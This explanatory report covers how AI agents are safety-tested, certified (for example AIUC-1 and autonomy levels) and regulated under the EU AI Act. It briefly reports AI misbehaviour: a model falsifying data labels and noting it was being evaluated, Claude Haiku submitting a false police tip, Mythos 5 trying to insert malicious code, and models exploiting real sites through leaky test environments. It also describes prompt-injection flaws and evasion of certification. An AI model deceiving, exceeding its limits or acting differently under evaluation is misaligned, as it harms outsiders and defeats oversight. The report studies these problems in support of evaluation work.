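In its 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI similarly tested the products end to end and found settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. The testers had some advantages that real attackers lack, including information about the safeguards' design and exemption from account bans. By the end of the work, AISI thought that anyone developing a universal attack would trigger many warnings in the process. Anyone reporting how long the attack took to build should therefore mention that the testers were exempt from bans.

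### How many agents have their own safety results

OpenAI's and Anthropic's products aren't typical. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for public information on 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that met their thresholds for autonomy and impact, were open to the public and could do general-purpose tasks without the user having to program them. These criteria excluded products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but not Claude Code, because people can use it for other work.

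Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demos, but didn't test the agents' behaviour. At least one other person reviewed each entry.

| Public information found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |
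| Sandboxing or another form of isolation | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card, so the total depends on how strict the definition is. heise online's *AI agents* reports that four of 13 highly autonomous agents disclose safety assessments, a much higher share than four of 30, although both figures describe the same market.

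The Index covers only public information, so an agent with no listed result may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index also predates every 2026 card discussed above, so the number of agents with published results may have grown.

Still, flaws in the search would not easily explain the pattern. More agents had published capability scores than safety results. Across eight safety fields, the researchers found no information for 66% of entries for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent they build on it.

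The AI Agent Index's entry for Gemini, for example, cites evaluations of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model when it lists the types of risk tested and the results of internal safety tests. A reader who wants to know how the agent behaves has to assume that the model's results also apply to the agent.

### Agents on other companies' models, and open-source harnesses

According to Staufer and colleagues, only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Most other agents rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A model's developer can't publish results for all of these products because it doesn't control their tools and permissions. The vendors can test their own products, but few have published results.

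Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries out a user's task without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no sandboxing. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but no results for Comet. Outside security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet in 2025, including one that made it treat the content of a malicious page as commands.

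HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents by filling in templates, and it runs only on OpenAI's models. An outside company tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot didn't publish the method or results. An agent's actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A business that sets up such an agent therefore can't learn much about it from OpenAI's tests of the model, or from knowing that someone tested Breeze.

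HubSpot can't test every agent its customers build, but it could test its default templates with and without approval and publish both sets of results. Vendors like HubSpot could start with a small comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran their grid inexpensively, so model fees needn't be an obstacle, though a serious attack test would also need skilled people.

Open-source harnesses make outside tests easier because anyone can inspect the code and run an exact version. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index had an open-source harness or framework. Of these, only Codex also had its own system card. The other six were Alibaba MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance Agent TARS, Gemini CLI, n8n and WRITER.

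With open code, it can be unclear who should publish a result. A project may release the harness, while each user chooses the model, tools and permissions. The project could publish tests of a few recommended configurations, but it can't describe a deployed configuration that someone else put together.

Outsiders also need more than code to check a claim. For example, they can't tell how often attacks on an open harness succeed just by reading its permission rules. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, some of them older than language models. They found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. This is a small sample from one field, so the percentages may not apply to commercial agents.

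### Standards and working conditions for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators decide what to test within limits that the developer largely sets, including how much time they have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it received four business days with Astra before release instead of the five OpenAI had agreed to. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment as a result.

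SecureBio made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluators have adopted. The standard covers evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

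Short testing periods are a bigger problem for agents than for bare models, because testers may need to build a harness, learn how the product works and raise the budget until the score stops improving. A reassuring result after four days is therefore weak evidence, since the testers may not have had time to find the right setup.

Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, according to OpenAI's card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks low rates in its tests are weak evidence of the model's alignment, because its time was limited and because Astra stated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort, that it was being evaluated.

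Standards for these tests are still at an early stage. AEF-1 is already in use, and SecureBio's disclosure under it shows the working conditions, but a reader also needs the exact configuration to know which agent a result describes. OpenAI asks for those details in its playbook, but it is itself a developer. The international network of government institutes has published a joint exercise on testing agents, with methods and findings that others can use, but it doesn't require anyone to report results in a common form. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent covered one product, and OpenAI called it a preliminary step.

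Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, called transparency "quite poor overall right now". Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. A standard for testing agents would therefore have to fix more conditions than one for bare models, or at least require testers to report them.

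Some of the proposed changes are still promises. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Earlier that month, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

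Embedded evaluators could examine configurations that outsiders never see, including internal research agents with safeguards off. They could also watch changes to a harness as they happen instead of getting a few days with a finished version. But Accenture has another business relationship with Anthropic, in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR notes that the firms don't address this potential conflict of interest in their press releases.

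Evidence from a test configuration can already change what a developer says about a model as a whole. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. Those evaluations revealed behaviour that tests of ordinary products might have missed, though they didn't measure how often a customer's agent misbehaves.

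## What a safety certificate for an agent would assert

A certificate lets a buyer rely on someone else's judgment of the test results. Demand for certificates is growing. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a certification process that keeps up with the technology. To use a certificate, a buyer has to know which agent the issuer examined and what the issuer concluded about it.

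### The parts of a certificate

The table shows a completed certificate for the hypothetical coding agent, based on the invented report from earlier. The certificate uses the requirement suggested for the agent's change plan, that the upper end of the 95% interval for attack success must stay below 12%.

| Part | Usable entry (invented) | Entry that is too vague |
|---|---|---|
| System | Fixwell 4.2.1 with Orrin 2, version 2026-08-14, high reasoning effort and four listed tools | "The Fixwell agent" |
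| Property | Attacks hidden in code, tickets or packages succeeded in 6.0% of runs, with an upper limit of 10.2% against a permitted 12% | "Secure against prompt injection" |
| Conditions of use | A developer approves every merge, the provider's cyber filter stays on, and customers add no tools | "Used as intended" |
| Evidence | 600 scored runs of 200 cases, with logs held by the testing laboratory | "Rigorous testing" |
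| Issuer | A named body, with its fees and its other business with the vendor | A logo |
| Expiry | 12 months, or the next material change if that comes sooner | No date |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A failed or missed retest, an undisclosed change, or a fault in the test environment | "At the issuer's discretion" |

The conditions of use are probably the hardest part to write. Brinsa describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a police tip form about an unsolved killing, claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene, and submitted the form, though a spam filter stopped the tip. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general.

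A certificate that repeated those prohibitions would have been accurate but of little use. A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything the issuer didn't think of is not certified. Brinsa similarly wants approval to cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant that drafts emails and an agent that sends them may use the same model, but they need separate approvals.

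Certificates for ordinary products already have terms for expiry and withdrawal. According to AI CERTs, a certificate from the testing company UL lasts three years, with annual surveillance visits. UL can suspend it without notice after a product change, and a manufacturer that loses the certificate must remove the mark.

### Certifying a company, a service or an agent

Vendors often display several certificates side by side, although the assessors behind them looked at different things.

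| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a pass tells a buyer of the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management system for AI | The company has a process for managing AI risks |
| SOC 2 | A service organisation's general controls | The company has controls for matters such as protecting customer data |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor picks, and the controls around it | The agent passed a set of tests in the configuration that the testers used |

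Assessors certify a company's management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms. The company with the coding agent could assign responsibilities, assess risks and review incidents properly and still sell an agent that leaks passwords. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers AIUC-1 assessments, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. SOC 2 has the same gap because it covers the vendor's organisation and not the risks specific to agents.

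The ISO scheme has stricter rules about who may issue the certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers' competence and independence, and ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* explains that the standard also provides a framework for accrediting UK certifiers. Such rules are needed because hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance and many of them are AI developers themselves, according to BSI, the British standards body.

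ISO/IEC 42006 also separates certifying from advising. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces examples of what a certifier may do without a conflict of interest. A certifier may teach public courses if it sticks to generic, publicly available information. Before an audit, it may look at what the client wants certified, but only to set the scope and check that the client is ready.

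The US standards agency NIST plans to extend its catalogue of security controls with versions for single-agent and multi-agent systems. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) gives an expected release between late 2026 and 2027. For coding agents, the existing rule of least privilege would mean limiting access to files, the network and individual tools. An assessor would be able to check these controls, but NIST doesn't issue certificates for agents.

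### AIUC-1's controls and tests

AIUC-1 is an agent certification scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

Most of the wording concerns what a vendor must have in place. Control B001, as LatticeFlow AI restates it, requires qualified third parties to run a programme of adversarial testing "aligned with a recognized adversarial threat taxonomy". CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists other requirements, including monitoring, alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, and outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. B001 in this form sets no maximum attack success rate, so a buyer who wants to know how often attacks succeeded needs the test report as well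 as the certificate.

The process starts with scoping. Schellman, the first authorised auditor, says that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, and that the assessment usually takes 4 to 8 weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the vendor close them, and then attacks the agent. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* puts the number of adversarial scenarios at over 5,000. The auditor examines the controls. According to Sensiba, this includes examining production code, configuration and logs. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter.

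In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's chief executive Rune Kvist says that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing, and that fixes can often cut such rates by 90%. The host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. The drop in success rates is evidence that the process makes agents safer against the tested attacks, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the vendor has just adjusted its safeguards to what the testers found.

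In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools, data flows and deployment context. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains.

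The coding tool Cursor, for example, is certified under AIUC-1. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, reports two rounds of testing and several thousand scenarios, covering Cursor's editor and its cloud agents in "a representative enterprise configuration". Testers exercised the model's own safeguards together with those in the harness, such as customer-written rules and a review step for risky commands, which has an advantage over testing either part alone.

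Cursor's announcement doesn't specify the model version or the rules and tools in the representative configuration. Cursor provides the full report, including the scope and detailed results, through its trust portal. A customer who has switched off the review step should check that report before assuming the certificate applies.

If a vendor ships a release every week, about 13 versions go out between quarterly retests, and any of them could contain a material change. Kvist says AIUC is experimenting with certifying a single customer's deployment, such as a bank's voice agent running with the bank's own policies. This would come closest to certifying a deployed configuration, but it would cost more and the certificate would apply only to that customer.

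### The issuer's interests

AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whereas outside bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where the rated companies pay the agencies, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

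The founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. AIUC told Insurance Journal (2025) that audit results determine the price and availability of cover, so safer agents get better terms. Kvist argues that rating agencies had no direct financial stake when their ratings turned out to be wrong, but AIUC does. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani says AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies while established insurers carry the risk. The insurers pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so it earns little or nothing if losses are large. Kvist adds that insurers would then stop working with it.

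This is a better incentive than the rating agencies had, but a limited one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor would pay $100,000 for certification and its policy would earn AIUC $20,000. Refusing the certificate costs AIUC $120,000. Granting it to an unsafe agent puts only the $20,000 at risk, unless the losses are bad enough to drive insurers away. So the threat of losing the insurers has to keep AIUC strict, and that threat may be weak while claims are few.

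Insured losses also leave out a lot of harm. Dattani himself says that companies write off many small AI losses without insurers seeing them. A leak that nobody notices produces no claim, and a vendor can hold a certificate without buying a policy.

AIUC's founders often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the body behind the UL mark, which insurers funded because they were paying for electrical fires. In AIUC's scheme, the companies that build the agents pay for certification, so the precedent supports involving insurers more than it supports having those companies pay.

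Dattani says that AIUC had to work "in a much more hands-on way" with its smallest customer to put the required security measures in place. That help probably made the agent safer, but it also meant that AIUC was partly testing its own advice. The help went well beyond the examples of acceptable contact in ISO/IEC 42006, although that standard doesn't govern AIUC-1.

Auditors have commercial interests too, since vendors choose them and can switch to others. The software company UiPath picked Schellman partly because of their long-standing relationship. An auditor who knows a client's systems well may find more problems, but may also be reluctant to report them. If one body tested the agent and an unconnected one sold the insurance, that would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, and the insurer would still have a reason to want rigorous testing because it would pay for losses.

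A public body would have no policies to sell, but it would still need access to the product. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AISI a chance to test it first. An issuer that needs the developer's consent for access can't certify a product if the developer refuses.

### Certificates for autonomy

Most proposals would certify that an agent is safe or secure. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certifying how far it acts without its user. They define five levels by the user's role:

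| Level | User's role | Coding agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code while the developer plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the plan and the work, and the developer can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the developer for guidance |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone except when blocked or when an action needs approval |
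| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the developer can only watch or switch it off |

A certificate would set the agent's highest permitted level of autonomy, given its technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer would give a third-party body an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level, along with a working copy of the agent for private testing. The body would then run its own evaluations and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

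A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool for manipulating a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also change how it divides work with the user. The developer would have to apply again, though the review could be faster if the change is minor.

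The proposal is a strong argument for certifying configurations. Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels while holding the model, tools, environment and user's request fixed. The levels differ in when the agent must stop and what the user can do. Much of that is in the harness, so nobody could issue such a certificate for the model alone.

Their suggested test is less convincing. Evaluators would run the agent without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent reached a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone would count as level 5. But a coding agent that merged broken code without asking anyone could fail the unassisted round and receive a lower level because it succeeded only with a person's corrections. Evaluators need to record separately whether the agent waited for permission and whether it did good work.

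A low level wouldn't guarantee safety either. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if a user can let it do something risky with a simple approval.

A certificate could also give an agent access rights. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that when an agent acts inside a user's account on someone else's platform, the platform couldn't refuse it merely for being automated if it was certified. The user would have to authorise the agent and be able to revoke its access, and the agent would have to meet requirements such as auditability and limits on data use. The paper's economic model suggests that this could encourage useful agents while leaving platforms free to block unsafe ones, but its simulations are illustrative, not estimated from real disputes. Certification mistakes would matter more under this scheme, because a wrongly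 certified agent could gain access to platforms that can now refuse it.

### Engines and aircraft

Aviation regulators approve parts and whole products separately. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, an engine design gets its own type certificate, and the engine's maker must provide approved instructions for installing and operating it. A large airliner may use only engines with such a certificate. The aircraft design also needs its own type certificate, with a data sheet that lists the permitted engines. The sheet for the Boeing 737-8, for instance, lists versions of the CFM LEAP-1B.

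Approving an engine doesn't establish how it will work on an aircraft, so the aircraft's maker also has to investigate in flight whether the installed engine stalls, surges or flames out dangerously. Fitting a different type of engine later requires approval of the changed design.

| Aviation | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| Engine type certificate | Approval of an exact model version, with its tested abilities and required filters |
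| Installation instructions | Harness settings the model needs, such as keeping its earlier reasoning, and settings nobody has tested |
| Aircraft type certificate that lists engines | Certificate for a harness version that lists the permitted models |
| Flight tests with the engine installed | Tests of each listed model in that harness |
| Airworthiness certificate for one aircraft | Check that one customer's settings match the certified ones |
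| Airworthiness directive after a defect | Order to correct or stop using the affected configurations |

This division would save some work, because every product's certificate could cite the model's capability tests. Each product would still need its own tests for attack resistance and unprompted overreach, so a certificate for one harness with three permitted models would need three sets of those tests.

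The analogy is weakest where the parts connect. Engineers can measure much of what passes between an engine and an aircraft, such as thrust, temperature and fuel flow, and set limits for each. A model and a harness exchange text, and nobody has a short list of measurements that predicts how safe a new pairing will be. A certifier who had approved GLM-5.2 based on its HarnessRisk results in Nanobot would have been badly wrong about its safety in OpenClaw.

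Physical parts can interact badly too. The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessors, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software to compensate, but a faulty sensor reading could make that software push the nose down repeatedly. This happened in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, although the engines had not failed. Parts need to be tested together, but testers can still miss a fault in how they interact.

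Agents are also easier to alter than aircraft, since a customer can connect a new tool in minutes. The row for the individual aircraft may therefore matter most for agents. The harness would have to compare its current settings with the certified ones every time it starts, and warn the customer if they differ.

### How long a pass holds

If an agent blocks every attack in 3,000 independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. Even if a certificate reported this result, a determined attacker could still have a decent chance of success. If the true rate were 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

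Attempts are rarely independent, so calculations that assume independence overstate how quickly the risk grows. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* cites tests in which attack success rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain. The rise is still large enough that a certificate should state how many attempts the testers had.

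Attackers also learn from the defences. "The Attacker Moves Second" reports that human red-teamers got past essentially every defence they faced. Labenz raised the paper with AIUC's founders and asked how they decide when to stop testing. Kvist answered that they make a judgment call, guided by what buyers will pay for, and add new attacks to the quarterly tests as they appear. A pass therefore partly reflects how much testing buyers will pay for.

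A more basic limit applies when the attacker can wait. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who has access to a system but doesn't interfere until it has been certified. During the assessment, the system behaves exactly like one that nobody has tampered with, so even a stricter test can't distinguish the two. Singh's experiments with simulated robots and tool-using agents suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

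The proof assumes that the certificate is permanent and that nobody acts on what happens after it is issued. Neither assumption holds if someone keeps monitoring the system and can revoke the certificate. In Singh's experiments, this reduced harm, but the systems also completed fewer tasks. AIUC-1's quarterly retests only partly address the problem, because an attacker who knows the schedule could still have most of three months to act between tests. Monitoring real use continuously would leave a smaller gap.

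A model might also behave differently under inspection even with no attacker involved. In AISI's tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic later replayed the situation, its newer models started the attack in 0% to 13% of cases, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI is less sure, because the newer models talk about being evaluated far more often. A certifier would have to choose between these explanations or, more sensibly, state on the certificate that the question is open.

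### Faulty tests and the duty to trace them

A certificate can also fail because the test went wrong. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases where its models had reached real systems through third-party test environments, according to a commentary in SC Media. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In an OpenAI test run with the evaluator Irregular, an environment that should have been isolated could reach the internet. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real site. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one issue in a single scenario.

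Such faults can harm outsiders and make the results hard to interpret. The models in Anthropic's incidents had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic first concluded that Claude believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, because the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. A score from that environment would be poor evidence of either good or bad behaviour.

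The SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, listing the environment or harness version, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and safeguard settings, and whether customers shared the infrastructure. Contracts would require an evaluator that finds a serious fault to notify every customer whose runs used the affected component, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. They would also let customers require the evaluator to trace their past runs and tell them which ones were affected.

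Suppose the laboratory that tested the agent for the invented certificate discovers in March that 50 of the 200 cases ran in a sandbox that accidentally blocked all network traffic. Attacks couldn't succeed in those cases, so all 36 successful attacks came from the other 150. Without the faulty cases, the attack success rate is 36 of 450 runs, or 8.0%, and the upper limit rises from 10.2% to 13.5%. The agent no longer meets the 12% requirement, although neither the model nor the harness has changed. If the laboratory can't tell which runs used the faulty sandbox, the issuer has to suspend the certificate or repeat the whole test.

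These faults are easier to prevent than to trace. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it short-lived credentials, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain the agent. The guidance covers the security of the test, not the validity of its results, but a certifier could reasonably require both.

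Tracing works only while the records exist. According to the commentary, by the time someone asks, logs may have expired and nobody may know which jobs used a changed configuration. The evaluator should therefore keep the run records for at least as long as the certificate is in force.

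## What the law attaches to the model, the system and the deployer

Certification is optional, but companies still have to follow the law. Few legal duties mention a harness. Most apply to a model, a finished system with a certain use, or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Depending on its use, an agent can fall under all of these duties or almost none.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes unusually clearly between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It covers companies that place either on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The rules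 for models and for systems therefore both apply, though the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Model duties and system duties in the EU

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, also need evaluations and adversarial testing. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether it counts as one of these, so the tools a harness supplies can affect the model's legal status.

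Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes closest to a request for tests in a harness. Under its appendix on elicitation, signatories should match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access, and take account of the systems they plan to build with it. They should also match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage.

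The Code therefore supports testing both product-like configurations and the strongest credible attacker. But it binds only the model developers that sign it, and a signatory can comply without testing any particular customer's harness.

The duties on systems are heaviest for "high-risk" ones, such as systems that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. *Article 11* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.

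These duties aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, many agents will fall outside them. The bug-fixing agent from earlier sections isn't on the high-risk list, so its vendor won't have to write this documentation. The vendor must still avoid the practices the Act bans and, since August 2026, has also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, reports that the Commission's guidance on this duty names agents as an example.

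The division between model and system also affects who enforces the rules. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its general-purpose model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and regulated products. Codex running an OpenAI model would normally come under this rule. If another company builds a harness around the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the agent.

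That arrangement can miss failures that come from the interaction between model and harness. The AI Office may see good results for the model, and the national authority may see a sensible list of permissions, but the failure may appear only when someone runs the model in its harness. The amendments require the authorities to cooperate, but they don't require anyone to test the same model in several harnesses.

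### Does any law require a record of the harness?

Gertler and colleagues surveyed the EU's AI Act and laws in Colorado, California and South Korea. They found duties that affect the harness, but none that prescribes a common record of it.

The EU's requirements for technical documentation are the best test of this claim because they are detailed. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, and the table compares that list with the eight components of a harness. The last column is an interpretation of what a provider might leave out, and a strict regulator could ask for more.

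| Harness component | Closest entry in Annex IV | Detail with no entry of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | The system's general logic and architecture | Rules for stopping or handing work to another agent |
| Context and memory | How software components feed into each other | What the agent keeps between jobs |
| Tools | Third-party tools used in development; outside software the system interacts with | The tools switched on in a given release |
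| Operational knowledge | Key design choices | The standing instructions |
| Sandboxing | Cybersecurity measures | Which tools run inside the sandbox |
| Permissions | Human oversight measures | The approval rule for each action |
| Verification and observability | Test procedures, test logs and signed reports | Checks during ordinary jobs |
| Runtime | Versions of relevant software; hardware | Retries, time limits and saved states |

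The claim holds for the EU. Every component fits somewhere in the list, but two providers could comply and still produce descriptions that nobody could compare. The annex requires "instructions for use", but these are for the deployer and are not operational knowledge for the model.

The larger gap is that Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes "made by the provider", which leaves out changes made by a customer who adds a connector or by an agent that edits its own settings. Such changes may still appear in the logs. Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logging that helps identify situations that may lead to a new risk or a "substantial modification" of the system. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the run records that Gertler and colleagues want, but it doesn't specify fields for the old value, the new value or the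 person who approved the change.

Ordinary logs may be inadequate even for the Act's own purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log might show that a manager clicked "approve" but not whether the manager had seen the relevant file.

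The record would also be of little use to the public. Technical documentation goes to regulators and outside assessors, so a buyer has no general right to read it.

### When a change creates a new provider

The Act's definition of a substantial modification is narrower than the definition of a material change that Gertler and colleagues use for logging. A change after release counts as substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system then needs a new assessment.

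Correcting a typo in a prompt would almost never require a new assessment. Moving GLM-5.2 from Nanobot to OpenClaw probably would if the agent were high-risk, because the Act requires such systems to resist attack and the move more than quadrupled attack success in HarnessRisk. A company would detect that increase only by testing both configurations, so it may have to run tests to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

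If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a reassessment. US regulators approve similar plans for changes to medical devices. This approach suits an agent that updates its notes within enforced limits better than one that can acquire any tool it finds.

The identity of the person making the change matters too. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

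- puts its own name on the system
- substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose a company buys a general office assistant and starts using it to rank job applicants. By changing the software's purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the software itself is unchanged. The original vendor then stops being the provider of that specific system.

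The 2026 amendments specify that the original vendor must still supply documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty is one of the few provisions that directly help a customer test a new configuration. However, a vendor can avoid it by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will have good reason to do so.

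The rules for becoming the provider of a *model* are different. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25.

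A new harness uses no training compute, so it can make the agent several times less safe without moving its builder closer to this threshold. Only the rules for systems can cover such a change.

Updates can also bring existing systems under the rules. A high-risk system that enters service before the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act's recitals treat a significant design change as in substance the same as a substantial modification. A vendor that updates its harness every week could lose this exemption quickly, or keep it for years if each update looks minor.

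CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibilities between suppliers. Until they are published, it is unclear how regulators will treat an unannounced model update or a new connector.

### Laws in the United States and South Korea

Among American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address severe risks from the most powerful models, while Colorado's SB 26-189 addresses the decisions a system influences.

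| Law | Who or what it covers | Main disclosures | Common harness record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A safety framework, a report with each new model and reports of serious incidents | No |
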